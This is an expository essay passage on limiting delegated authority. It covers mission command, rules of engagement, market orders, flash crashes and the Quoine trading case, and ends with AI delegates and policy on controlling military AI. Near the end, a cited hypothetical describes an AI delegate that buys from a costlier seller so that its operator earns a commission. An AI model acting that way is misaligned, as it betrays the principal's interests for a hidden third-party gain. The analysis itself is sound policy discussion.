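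Sometimes the parties can work around the limit. An agent who cannot pay more than 75 may still be able to collect the machine at the buyer's expense or sign a service contract. Schelling makes a similar point about wage talks, where fringe benefits can let one side give way without visibly abandoning its wage figure.

The other side may also be able to approach the people whose support the negotiator needs. When the International Monetary Fund was negotiating with the Italian government in 1977, unions and left-wing parties opposed the Fund's demands for austerity. According to Putnam, the Fund's negotiator consulted them directly and changed the proposal to emphasize long-term investment, while keeping the short-term demands. The Communists supported the new version at first, but their support later collapsed because the party was divided.

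In a lawsuit, a judge may be able to require the principal to take part in settlement talks. Before a settlement conference in one case, a federal magistrate in Wisconsin ordered the companies to send representatives who had authority to settle. The Joseph Oat Corporation, which did not intend to pay anything, sent only a lawyer. The trial court ordered it to pay $5,860 toward its opponents' costs, and in *G. Heileman Brewing Co. v. Joseph Oat Corp.* (1989) a closely divided Seventh Circuit upheld the penalty. The majority explained that the representative had to be able to commit the company to a position but remained free to refuse every offer. Judge Frank Easterbrook, dissenting, pointed out that Heileman wanted $4 million and that most companies leave decisions of that size to their boards, so a single executive might not have had authority to settle either.

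A 1993 change to the federal rules partly addressed his objection. Rule 16 now allows a judge to require that a party or its representative be present or reachable to consider a settlement. According to the drafters' notes, there may be nobody who can settle on the spot when a case involves a government agency or a large sum. The court should then expect only access to someone with a major role in recommending a settlement to the decision-maker. Such an order leaves the limit on the lawyer's authority in place, but it makes it harder for a company to benefit from keeping its decision-makers out of reach.

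## Military orders: stating the purpose and limiting the means

When France offered Livingston and Monroe far more land than their instructions mentioned, they had no time to ask Washington and had to work out for themselves what their government would want. Army officers often face this problem because a battle can change faster than headquarters can send new orders. Many armies therefore teach *mission command*, in which commanders state the purpose of an operation and the result they want, and let subordinates choose how to achieve it.

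The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) traces the idea to Prussia, where officers began reforming the army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, argued that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to state the objective and the essential tasks and leave the rest to the officers on the spot. The German army wrote this approach, *Auftragstaktik* ("mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

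American commanders had sometimes worked this way without a doctrine. In April 1864, during the Civil War, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, but left him "free to execute it in your own way". He also asked to see a plan. Sherman sent one within a week and added that he would keep the Confederate army too busy to send troops against Grant. Sherman's reply let Grant check that he had been understood.

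### The seven principles and the commander's intent

The U.S. Army lists seven principles:

- **Competence:** commanders and subordinates have the training and experience to do their jobs.
- **Mutual trust:** each can rely on the other, usually because they have worked together.
- **Shared understanding:** they see the situation and the problem in much the same way.
- **Commander's intent:** the commander states the purpose and the desired result.
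- **Mission orders:** orders set out what to achieve and leave out how to do it.
- **Disciplined initiative:** subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits, then act to achieve the intent.
- **Risk acceptance:** commanders accept reasonable risks and support subordinates who make honest mistakes in training.

A statement of *commander's intent* can have three elements. The purpose is the broader reason for the operation. The key tasks are what the force as a whole must do, such as hold a certain hill. The end state is how things should stand when the operation is over. Commanders write the statement themselves and keep it to a short paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it.

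The intent also limits initiative. A subordinate who wants to depart from the plan has to consider whether doing so would serve the intent and whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting other units. The subordinate asks first if there is time, but must act and report later if there isn't or if the radio is dead. An officer who does nothing because the orders did not cover the situation has therefore failed in a duty. Under this doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for the result.

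### Two orders for the same convoy

Suppose a flood has contaminated a town's wells, and a captain sends a lieutenant there with six trucks and 12,000 liters of drinking water. A detailed order might read:

*Leave at 7 a.m. Take the river road and cross the bridge. Unload all the water at the school by 10 a.m. and return the same way.*

A mission order might read:

*People in the valley are starting to drink from the river. Keep them from falling ill until engineers restore the supply on Thursday. Get water to the town first. By tonight, everyone in the valley should have clean water to drink, and your trucks should be ready to go out again. Stay off the hill road until noon, because ambulances need it.*

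The lieutenant then finds that things have changed and cannot reach the captain.

| What the lieutenant finds | Under the detailed order | Under the mission order |
|---|---|---|
| The residents have moved from the school to a church | Has no authority to unload anywhere else | Takes the water to the church |
| The town has clean water again, but the next village has none | Has no authority to go on to the village | Takes the water to the village and reports it later |
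| The bridge is down at 9 a.m., leaving only the hill road | Has no authority to change the route | Waits until noon, then takes the hill road |

A sensible lieutenant would probably go to the church under either order, but under the detailed one he would risk the captain's disapproval. In the village case, the words "in the valley" matter because if the captain had written only about the town, the lieutenant would have to know what the captain's own superior was trying to achieve. This is one reason the U.S. Army wants subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels up.

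The lieutenant waits at the bridge because the water will still arrive by tonight after a three-hour delay, while six trucks on the hill road could hold up an ambulance. Because the captain explained the restriction, the lieutenant could also tell when it no longer applied, for example if he met the last ambulance coming down at 10 a.m. Giving the reason for a limit helps a subordinate apply it sensibly, but it also makes it easier for him to argue that the limit doesn't apply.

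Detailed orders are still useful in some cases. If twenty convoys had to share one bridge, each would need an exact time to cross. According to the manual, the need for detail can also vary within a single operation, since landing troops by helicopter takes precise timing but their movements on the ground afterwards need less direction.

### Rules of engagement

*Rules of engagement* are orders that state when, where and against whom soldiers may use force. They apply whatever the mission is. They can also require a higher commander to decide some matters, such as whether to use a certain weapon or fire across a border. Under American rules, commanders keep the right and duty to defend their units against an actual or imminent attack.

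Suppose the water convoy is in a country at war, and armed men have blocked the road but are not threatening anyone. The rules allow the lieutenant to use force in self-defense, but only the brigade commander may authorize force to clear a road. The lieutenant can negotiate, look for another route or ask the brigade commander for permission. He may not shoot his way through, even if the people in the valley will otherwise go without clean water tonight. If the men open fire, he may fire back, whatever the mission order says about arriving on time.

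The intent would let him depart from the captain's route but not from the rules. Similarly, even the broadest general wording in the powers of attorney described earlier does not include the power to make gifts. Someone under pressure to get a result is badly placed to judge whether that result justifies exceeding a limit on force. However, a rule may be wrong for a situation its drafters did not foresee, and if the radio is dead, nobody can change it in time.

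The rules still leave room for judgment. If one of the men raises his rifle, the lieutenant has to decide within a second or two whether the man is about to shoot. Force can also comply with the rules but defeat the purpose of the order. If the convoy wins a lawful gunfight that destroys the village's only water tank, the lieutenant has broken no rule but has left the village worse off.

### The Hentsch mission, September 1914

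In early September 1914, the German army was advancing on Paris when a gap opened between its First Army, under Alexander von Kluck, and its Second Army, under Karl von Bülow. French and British troops began moving into the gap. The chief of the general staff was another Helmuth von Moltke, the nephew of the Prussian reformer. He stayed at his headquarters in Luxembourg and on September 8 sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, his head of foreign intelligence, to visit the armies by car.

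Hentsch had only spoken instructions, and accounts of them differ. In a statement that Roads to the Great War (2024) reprints, he wrote that he was "in case of necessity to order the retreat of the whole army" to a line through Reims and Soissons, and that he had full powers to give orders in the name of the supreme command. The army's 1917 inquiry described a narrower task. If the armies on the right had already begun to retreat, he was to direct their movements so that the gap closed.

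Hentsch reached Bülow that evening. According to *Peebles Profiles Episode XI*, Bülow was deeply depressed, believed his army was close to destruction and suggested a retreat. The next morning Bülow learned that the British had crossed the Marne, and his Second Army began to withdraw. Hentsch had gone on to First Army, which was attacking the French to its west with some success. *Diary September 9, 1914* recounts his warning that Second Army was being forced back and that First Army might be surrounded, so both had to retreat to the river Aisne. By his own account, he told First Army that he had full powers. First Army retreated, and Germany lost its chance of taking Paris quickly.

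The chief of the German general staff expected its officers to know his wishes and let them give orders on his behalf. First Army therefore could believe Hentsch for much the same reason that a supplier can believe a store manager. Hentsch's own claim to full powers would have been weak evidence, but Moltke had sent him, and officers in his position commonly had such powers. The American general Peyton March nevertheless thought Hentsch had far exceeded his authority. *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) quotes March's amazement that senior commanders had obeyed "a perfectly unknown lieutenant colonel".

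Historians disagree about Hentsch's actual authority partly because nobody wrote the instructions down. Moltke died in 1916, before the inquiry, and Hentsch died in 1918, before the public quarrel over the battle in the 1920s. According to *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4*, it is still unclear whether Hentsch could order a retreat. The inquiry cleared him. Under its narrower version of his instructions, the condition was met because Second Army was withdrawing by the time he gave First Army its orders, but he may have encouraged that withdrawal when he discussed it with Bülow the night before.

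Historians also argue about whether the retreat threw away a victory or saved First Army from encirclement. The participants' accounts are unreliable on this question. In his memoirs (*Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, 1920), von Kluck insisted that the supreme command had imposed the retreat on him, but he had a reason to say so because many people blamed him for it.

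Moltke could have avoided much of this with one written sentence stating whether Hentsch was allowed to start a retreat or only to direct one that had already begun. American doctrine now tells commanders to identify the decisions they are keeping for themselves, and the retreat of two armies seems an obvious one.

### Preaching and practice

General Mark Milley, then the American army's chief of staff, said that "we preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it" from day to day. General Stephen Townsend, who was in charge of training, said many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". According to the U.S. Army article that quotes them, years of mandatory training had left junior leaders with fewer chances to lead.

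Some of the confusion arose because, from 2012, the army had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a set of staff functions and the computer systems that supported them. Stenson and Crisco (2019), in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, explain that in its 2019 manual the army brought back the term "command and control" for the general activity and kept "mission command" for its own way of doing it.

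A clearer definition of mission command may not help much. In *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, Payne (2019), a senior enlisted soldier, thought the old doctrine was both too vague and too prescriptive. After reading it, senior leaders expected to keep a good deal of control, while their subordinates expected more freedom. He proposed defining fewer terms and having officers and sergeants study past battles together. He also retold a story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who asked everyone at a briefing whether they understood the mission. They all said yes, then started asking each other questions as soon as he left the room. They did not trust him enough to admit they were confused, and rewriting the order would not have fixed that.

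This reply is persuasive, but it makes the doctrine hard to test, because its defenders can blame any operation that goes badly on too little trust. The evidence on both sides consists mostly of officers' impressions, and none of these sources measures how often commanders override their subordinates.

Better communications may make the problem worse. In one of the officers' papers summarized in Air University's *Mission Command*, Salvatore Corrado (2025) warns that senior leaders who can watch a battle in real time feel compelled to step in when a subordinate does something unexpected. Brough McDonald (2025) argues instead that AI systems can give subordinates a shared picture of the battle and so let them act more independently. Both could be right, since the same information can help subordinates decide for themselves and lead their superiors to intervene.

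### Giving intent to AI systems

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues that an AI system can itself be the subordinate. Nichols, a cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, runs dozens of AI delegates as a hobby to look for and buy underpriced computer hardware, and he expects them to follow his intent when they cannot reach him. He wants the military to organize such systems into units under human commanders, test them on the tasks they will perform, and watch how they behave when cut off from their commanders.

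He acknowledges that AI systems differ from human subordinates in some ways. He cites tests in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A captain who has seen a lieutenant manage something hard can usually trust him with something easy, but it isn't safe to assume the same of an AI system. Many systems may also run on the same model and share a hidden flaw. He accepts that the human commander must answer for everything the systems do, because an AI system has no career to lose.

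Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, object that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" or judge the moral weight of consequences. They would give such systems more freedom in sorting intelligence but require immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. They concede that getting approval takes time, but think the delay allows better judgment.

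Neither side offers much evidence. Annett and Giordano report no test of how well AI systems interpret intent, and the systems improved greatly in the following year. Nichols relies on his own experience, which nobody else has checked, and a mistake costs him only money. He also points out that the best systems can now complete tasks that would take a human expert more than 16 hours. But a system that can do that could still unload the water at an empty school. A better test would be to give a system an order and a purpose, change the circumstances so that the two conflict, and compare its choices with those of experienced officers.

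The two proposals are more alike in practice than they sound. Nichols suggests starting with about six ten-person units, each including a lawyer, and using them for a year on intelligence and cyber operations, but not for physical force.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires people who use these weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). According to Nichols, the directive does not cover autonomous cyber operations or systems that are not weapons, so most of the work he proposes would fall outside it. A House committee's bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

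On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Nichols calls this a rewrite, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires "an update" to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nichols argues that only something able to break a rule can respect one, so the phrase suits subordinates better than tools. The memorandum gives this reading little support, since it defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals and keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI.

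It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action as needed. This requirement is hard to reconcile with a system whose main advantage is that it keeps operating when nobody can reach it. A commander could restrict the system in advance to a specified area, period and set of actions, but could not correct a misreading of the intent until contact resumed.

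Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rushed update could put American and allied troops at risk, and asked what would protect them if the update cut back testing or human judgment over the use of force. The update was due September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027.

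## Limit orders, standing instructions and proxy bids

People sometimes leave instructions with machines, which carry them out exactly as worded, whatever their purpose. For example, an investor tells her brokerage's computer to sell if a share falls to $45, or a bidder gives an auction site her highest price. The machine can't use discretion as a human agent who understands the purpose could, so the person has to put all the judgment into the instruction, usually before knowing what the conditions will be.

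### Market, limit and stop orders

An investor who wants to sell shares can choose among three basic instructions. A *market order* is to sell at once for the best price available. A *limit order* sets the lowest price the investor will take. A *stop order* does nothing until the share trades at or below a chosen *stop price*, and then, under FINRA's definition, becomes a market order. If the price looks wrong at that point, a broker with time-and-price discretion could wait, but the computer handling the order cannot.

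Suppose the retired teacher owns 100 shares of X, which fall from $50 to $36 in four minutes. The table shows what happens to each kind of order if she places it at 10:00.

| Time | Best price available | Market order | Limit order at $51 | Stop order at $45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $50 | Sells at $50 | Waits | Waits |
| 10:01 | $48 | | Waits | Waits |
| 10:02 | $45 | | Waits | A trade at $45 turns it into a market order |
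| 10:03 | $39 | | Waits | Sells at $39 |
| 10:04 | $36 | | Waits | |

The market order brings her $5,000. The limit order brings her nothing, and she still owns the shares, now worth $3,600. The stop order brings her $3,900. She probably chose $45 hoping to get $4,500, but the buyers at that price had gone by the time her order reached the market.

A limit order therefore controls the price but not whether a sale happens. A stop order, once triggered, makes a sale very likely but doesn't control the price. She could have combined the two in a *stop-limit order*, with a stop price of $45 and a limit of $43. It would not have sold at $39, which would have helped her if the shares recovered but increased her losses if they kept falling. No order can guarantee both a sale and a price, because nobody is obliged to buy her shares at $45.

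### May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. They had already been slipping because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to the final report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, the investor's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) explains that the program had no limit on price or time.

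In a calm market, setting sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume stops a big seller from swamping the buyers. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If it reaches 100,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 9,000 a minute, even if hardly anyone wants to keep them. That morning, traders had offered to buy about 100,000 E-Mini contracts. By 2:40 p.m. the figure was 15,000, and a few minutes later it was about 1,000. The program finished in about 20 minutes. The same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using some manual trading and programs that, unlike this one, took account of price and time.

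The panic then spread to individual shares. Procter & Gamble was down 23% one minute and 36% the next, then rose more than 25% in five minutes. Many professional traders had stopped buying because they had reached their own risk limits or suspected that their price data were wrong. For some shares, the only offers left were *stub quotes*, absurd prices that dealers post because they are required to quote something. A market order takes the best price available, so some investors' orders traded at a penny and others at $100,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

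Stop orders may have worsened the market's fall on May 6, 2010, because each forced sale can push the price down to the next investor's stop price. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) treats this chain reaction as a hypothesis. The futures exchange already had software to prevent such a chain reaction. At 2:45 p.m. it paused E-Mini trading for five seconds because the next trades would have set one off, and the price then rebounded.

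After the close, the exchanges and FINRA canceled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because the prices were more than 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. About 70% of the securities that had fallen that far were exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like a company's. The cancellations did not help an investor whose order had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price.

Regulators responded with limits that apply to the whole market, regardless of the instructions investors have given. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that exchanges began testing new rules for canceling trades in September. The SEC then approved a ban on stub quotes. In 2013, exchanges began using price bands, which block trades too far from a share's recent price and can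 lead to a pause in trading.

### August 24, 2015

The new limits did not prevent another chaotic morning on August 24, 2015. In the first 15 minutes of trading, more than 20% of the companies in the S&P 500 and 40% of those in the Nasdaq 100 traded over 10% below their previous close, according to CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016). Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times that day, and 1,058 of the halts were in just 327 ETFs and similar products.

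Trading halts protect investors from extreme prices, but they can also make prices harder to judge. When dealers can't see what the shares held by a fund are worth, they bid cautiously for the fund. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a financial adviser who set stop orders 15% down, intending to limit his loss to that amount, but lost about 30%. The orders worked as designed, because a stop order does not guarantee the sale price.

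Analysts disagreed about whether stop orders had caused the fall or had only been affected by it. The New York Stock Exchange still decided to stop accepting them, according to Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders*, though brokers could hold such instructions on their own computers and send a market order when the stop price was reached. In 2016 FINRA urged firms to warn customers about the risks. National Law Review's *FINRA Issues Guidance with Respect to Stop Orders and Volatile Market Conditions* lists making the stop-limit order the default among the safeguards FINRA suggested. That would have helped on both of these days, because prices recovered, but in a crash that lasts it could leave customers holding shares they had meant to sell.

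### A secret maximum

In *proxy bidding*, a bidder on an auction site such as eBay enters the most she is willing to pay. The site then bids for her, raising her bid only as far as needed to keep her in the lead.

Suppose bids on a camera rise in steps of $1. Ben enters a maximum of $70, and Ann enters $100. The site raises Ben's bid to $70 and Ann's to $71. If nobody else bids, Ann pays $71 and keeps the remaining $29. When customers named their own price on Priceline, the company kept such savings.

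If the camera is worth $100 to Ann, she has little reason to enter a maximum other than $100. Her maximum determines whether she wins, but the next-highest maximum largely determines what she pays. If she entered $80, she would lose to a rival at $90, even though she could have won the camera for $91. If she entered $120 against a rival at $110, she would win but pay $111 for something worth $100 to her.

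This works only if her maximum stays secret. A seller who knew it could ask a friend to bid $99, and Ann would pay $100. Schelling's buyer gained by showing the seller his cap, but that cap was well below what the house was worth to him, whereas Ann's maximum is the full amount the camera is worth to her.

Ann also has to trust the site. If it takes 10% of the sale price, a fake bid of $99 would earn it an extra $2.90. She couldn't detect the fraud from the result, because a real rival might have bid $99. She can check that the site stayed within her limit, but not that it got her the lowest price it could.

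Many bidders wait until the last moment, even though a bidder with a faithful proxy could enter her maximum on the first day and forget about the auction. *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions* (Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels, 2002) compares eBay, where auctions ended at a fixed time, with Amazon's auction site, where they continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. On eBay, 40% of the computer auctions and 59% of the antiques auctions received their last bid in the final five minutes, compared with about 3% on Amazon.

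One explanation for late bidding is that some people don't use the proxy as intended. Say Ben would pay $90 but enters only $30, planning to raise his bid whenever someone beats it. If Ann enters her maximum of $100 on Monday, Ben keeps raising his bid until he reaches $90, and she pays $91. If she bids in the last few seconds, he has no time to respond, and she pays $31. Her gain is then $69 rather than $9, so waiting gives her a larger gain on average as long as the chance of her late bid failing to arrive is below about 87%. On Amazon, her late bid would have given Ben another ten minutes to respond. Experts also have a reason to bid late on antiques, since others may take their early bids as a sign that a piece is genuine.

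The two sites differed in other ways, but Ockenfels and Roth later ran a laboratory experiment with Dan Ariely and found that the ending rule alone was enough to produce the difference in late bidding.

### Standing payments

With a *standing order*, a customer tells the bank to pay a fixed amount regularly, such as $900 in rent each month. A *direct debit* lets the company being paid, such as an electricity supplier, decide how much to collect each month, so the customer needs more protection.

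In the European Union, customers can have their bank cap the size or frequency of direct debits in euros, and can get a payment refunded within eight weeks without giving a reason. American rules rely more on notice. If the amount of an automatic withdrawal changes, the customer must normally receive ten days' written notice, though the customer may agree to be notified only when the bill falls outside a set range, such as $50 to $120. The customer can stop a payment by telling the bank at least three business days beforehand. Stopping or reversing a payment does not cancel the debt.

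Refunds are practical because the bank knows who received the money and can usually recover it. A share trade is harder to undo, since the buyer may resell within seconds. A trading firm therefore needs limits that apply before its orders reach the market.

### Knight Capital and limits before the trade

Knight Capital was an American firm that executed share orders for other brokers' customers. Its software split each order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough. UNSW Centre for Law, Markets and Regulation's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* explains that on August 1, 2012, a coding defect kept the software from detecting when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 small customer orders. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* says Knight traded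 more than 397 million shares and ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the firm lost more than $460 million and nearly went bankrupt.

According to the SEC's order, the failure occurred because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. Knight's staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the other seven.

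A cap on the size of each order would have done little, because Knight traded only about 100 shares for every order it sent. Knight had set a cumulative limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not linked that account to automatic controls on the firm's total exposure. Even if the positions came to only $4.5 billion, Knight was adding $100 million a minute on average and would have passed the $2 million limit in less than two seconds, too fast for an employee watching a screen to enforce it.

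The SEC had adopted its *market access rule* in 2010 to prevent such failures. A brokerage that sends orders directly to an exchange must have controls that check each order before it reaches the market and block errors, duplicates and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked adequate safeguards and did not adequately review whether the ones it had worked. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of what the error had already cost, so for a firm that understood the danger, avoiding the loss was a much stronger reason to connect the cap than avoiding the fine.

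### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Knight's software malfunctioned, but in *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case, the trading programs followed their code and still produced an absurd result.

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin and ether. By its own estimate, it also did about 98% of the *market-making*, which means posting offers to buy and sell so that customers have someone to trade with. B2C2, an English company, was also a market-maker on the exchange. Its software normally calculated prices from the best 20 orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04 in April 2017.

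The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out what went wrong:

1. On April 13, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its own market-making program, which stopped posting offers. Someone had switched off the alert that would have revealed this.
2. By April 19, so few orders were left that Quoine's system misjudged the accounts of two customers who had borrowed ether. It treated them as unable to cover their loans and automatically placed market orders to buy ether for them.
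3. The best offers it could find included B2C2's, at the fallback price. In 13 trades, the customers bought about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate, they would have paid about 12.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine cited a warning on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the company had not properly notified customers of a new term.

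Quoine mainly argued that the trades were based on a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. But both sides had traded by computer around midnight, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until morning, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

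Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face that night, when B2C2 would surely have noticed that something was wrong. Four of the five refused, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not reserved a right to check the results. The majority looked instead at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the code until the trades. B2C2 would probably have lost if he had chosen the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would accept it and intending to profit, or if he had learned of the breakdown that evening and left the program running to exploit it. The trial judge found that he had done neither. Boonen had added the price mainly to keep his software running and protect his company, and had thought a trade at that price unlikely.

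The majority also found no mistake about a term of the contract. The customers had wrongly assumed that Quoine's platform would work properly, but both programs could accept the price.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had more or less answered that question when he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since nobody had shown that this would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

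Mance's answer seems fairer on these facts, because B2C2 had done nothing to earn about 3,000 bitcoin. But his condition may be hard to meet in a fast market. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, though Quoine's opponents did not rely on this.

A limit price would have avoided most of the loss. If Quoine's system had been capped at 0.08 bitcoin per ether, twice the going rate, the customers would have spent at most about 25 bitcoin. The usual risk of a limit order is that it goes unfilled, so the system might not have bought enough ether to repay their loans.

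The majority's approach depends on B2C2's program being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The judges could trace the 10-bitcoin price to the code that produced it and ask why Boonen had written that code. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have "a mind of its own", and Gilbert + Tobin question whether the reasoning applies to less predictable systems.

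## How the nine arrangements compare, and what carries over to AI delegates

A stop order can do only one thing, but an AI delegate built on a language model chooses among actions that nobody listed in advance, much as a store manager does. Unlike the manager, it is software, so other software can check the actions it attempts and block them. The table compares how the nine arrangements limit authority.

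| Arrangement | What the principal limits | Can outsiders see the limit? | When someone checks | What follows an excess | What keeps the agent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of attorney | Subjects, plus acts that need a specific grant | Yes, if they read the document | Before the act, when a bank reads it; afterwards, if someone goes to court | A bank that acted in good faith is safe; the agent must make good the loss | Family ties, duty of loyalty, court review |
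| Company signing rules | Type and amount of commitment | Rarely, apart from entries in a public register | Before signing | The company often has to perform, and can pursue the employee | Second signatures, separation of duties |
| Purchase cards | Amount of each purchase | Rarely | Before or at payment, then on the monthly statement | The order does not bind the government unless an official adopts it | Approving officials, audits |
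| Brokerage accounts | Who picks investments, who can withdraw money | The customer's firm can; the other side of the trade cannot | When the firm accepts the account, then soon after each order | The trade stands; the customer has a claim against the broker | Supervisors, regulators |
| Diplomats | Terms, and power to bind the state | Full powers, yes; instructions, usually no | Before signing, and again at ratification | A secret limit does not release the state; an unratified treaty does not bind it | Recall, loss of a career |
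| Union negotiators | Power to conclude the contract | Usually | After the talks, by a vote | A no vote reopens the talks; a secret limit does not help the union | The vote, union elections |
| Buyers with a fixed ceiling | Price | Yes, on purpose | During the talks | A seller who knows the ceiling cannot enforce a higher price | Directors, commissions |
| Military orders | Means, above all force | Seldom | Before the act if there is time, otherwise in a later report | Often nobody can undo the act; the officer answers for it | Training, trust, discipline |
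| Limit orders and proxy bids | Price or quantity | Often, for a limit order waiting on an exchange; no, for a proxy bidder's maximum | Before every trade, automatically | The software normally blocks it; a trade that gets through usually stands | Nothing tempts the program, though a site's owner might cheat |

Principals mostly require extra consent for acts that are hard to reverse. An agent with a general power of attorney can sell a house but cannot give away $50, and American commanders keep certain decisions for themselves. For stock and stationery, where a bad purchase costs a known amount, a spending cap and a later review are usually enough.

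A cap and a review also make up for each other's weaknesses. A cap on each purchase does not stop a cardholder from placing two orders 22 minutes apart, so someone has to review the pattern of orders. But review alone comes too late when the agent is fast, as Knight Capital found.

When an agent exceeds a limit, who bears the loss usually depends on whether the other side had been told of the limit. The shop owner's letter protected her from the $8,000 order, while the union that had not disclosed Biggar's restriction had to sign. Governments have sometimes set different rules. A German owner generally has to honor a Prokurist's contract even with a supplier who knew of the cap, and an American supplier cannot enforce an order beyond a cardholder's authority even if nobody mentioned the limit. A sensible rule would put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most easily. With an AI delegate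 that will often be the principal, who can send a limit to every supplier with almost no effort.

### Interfaces in place of penalties

Most of what keeps human agents honest depends on their having something to lose, but an AI delegate has no job, license or savings. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) accepts this but argues that the threat of loss is less necessary for software, because software can act only through other people's systems.

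A language model by itself only produces text. To buy something, it normally has to use the seller's *application programming interface* (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. It must supply the product number, the address, the card details and proof of who the customer is. The seller's system then sends a request to the bank's system, and either system can reject the purchase.

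Desai and Riedl imagine a historian who tells an AI delegate to acquire anything on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy of a rare book costs $24 million because two sellers' pricing programs have been raising their prices in response to each other. The delegate tries to buy it, but the bank's system declines the payment because the price exceeds her credit limit, so the order fails without anyone having to sue.

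The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the bank set the credit limit to protect itself, without knowing what the historian wanted to spend. If her limit were $20,000, the delegate could pay $15,000 for a book she valued at $200. She could dispute the charge afterwards, but she would be better off with a cap of her own, which the same interfaces could enforce just as easily.

Some AI delegates also operate a computer through its screen or command line, as a person would, and can reach sites that offer them no special interface. Desai and Riedl reply that those sites still require a login and a payment. But a login shows only whose account it is, so the retired teacher's brokerage could not tell her from a nephew who knew her password. An AI delegate should therefore have its own credentials.

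Interfaces don't keep a delegate loyal either. A delegate told to buy a phonograph for less than $450 might choose one at $350 when an identical model costs $300 elsewhere, because the company that runs the delegate earns a commission from the more expensive seller. Every system along the way would approve the purchase. Desai and Riedl want developers to train AI systems to avoid such conflicts of interest. The principal could also compare prices afterwards, much as a regulator calculates a cost-to-equity ratio to look for churning.

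### Intelligent delegation and delegation envelopes

Even if interfaces can enforce limits, someone still has to decide what the limits should be. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a framework that borrows from human organizations. It defines delegation to include transferring authority and settling who answers for the result, as well as dividing up the task.

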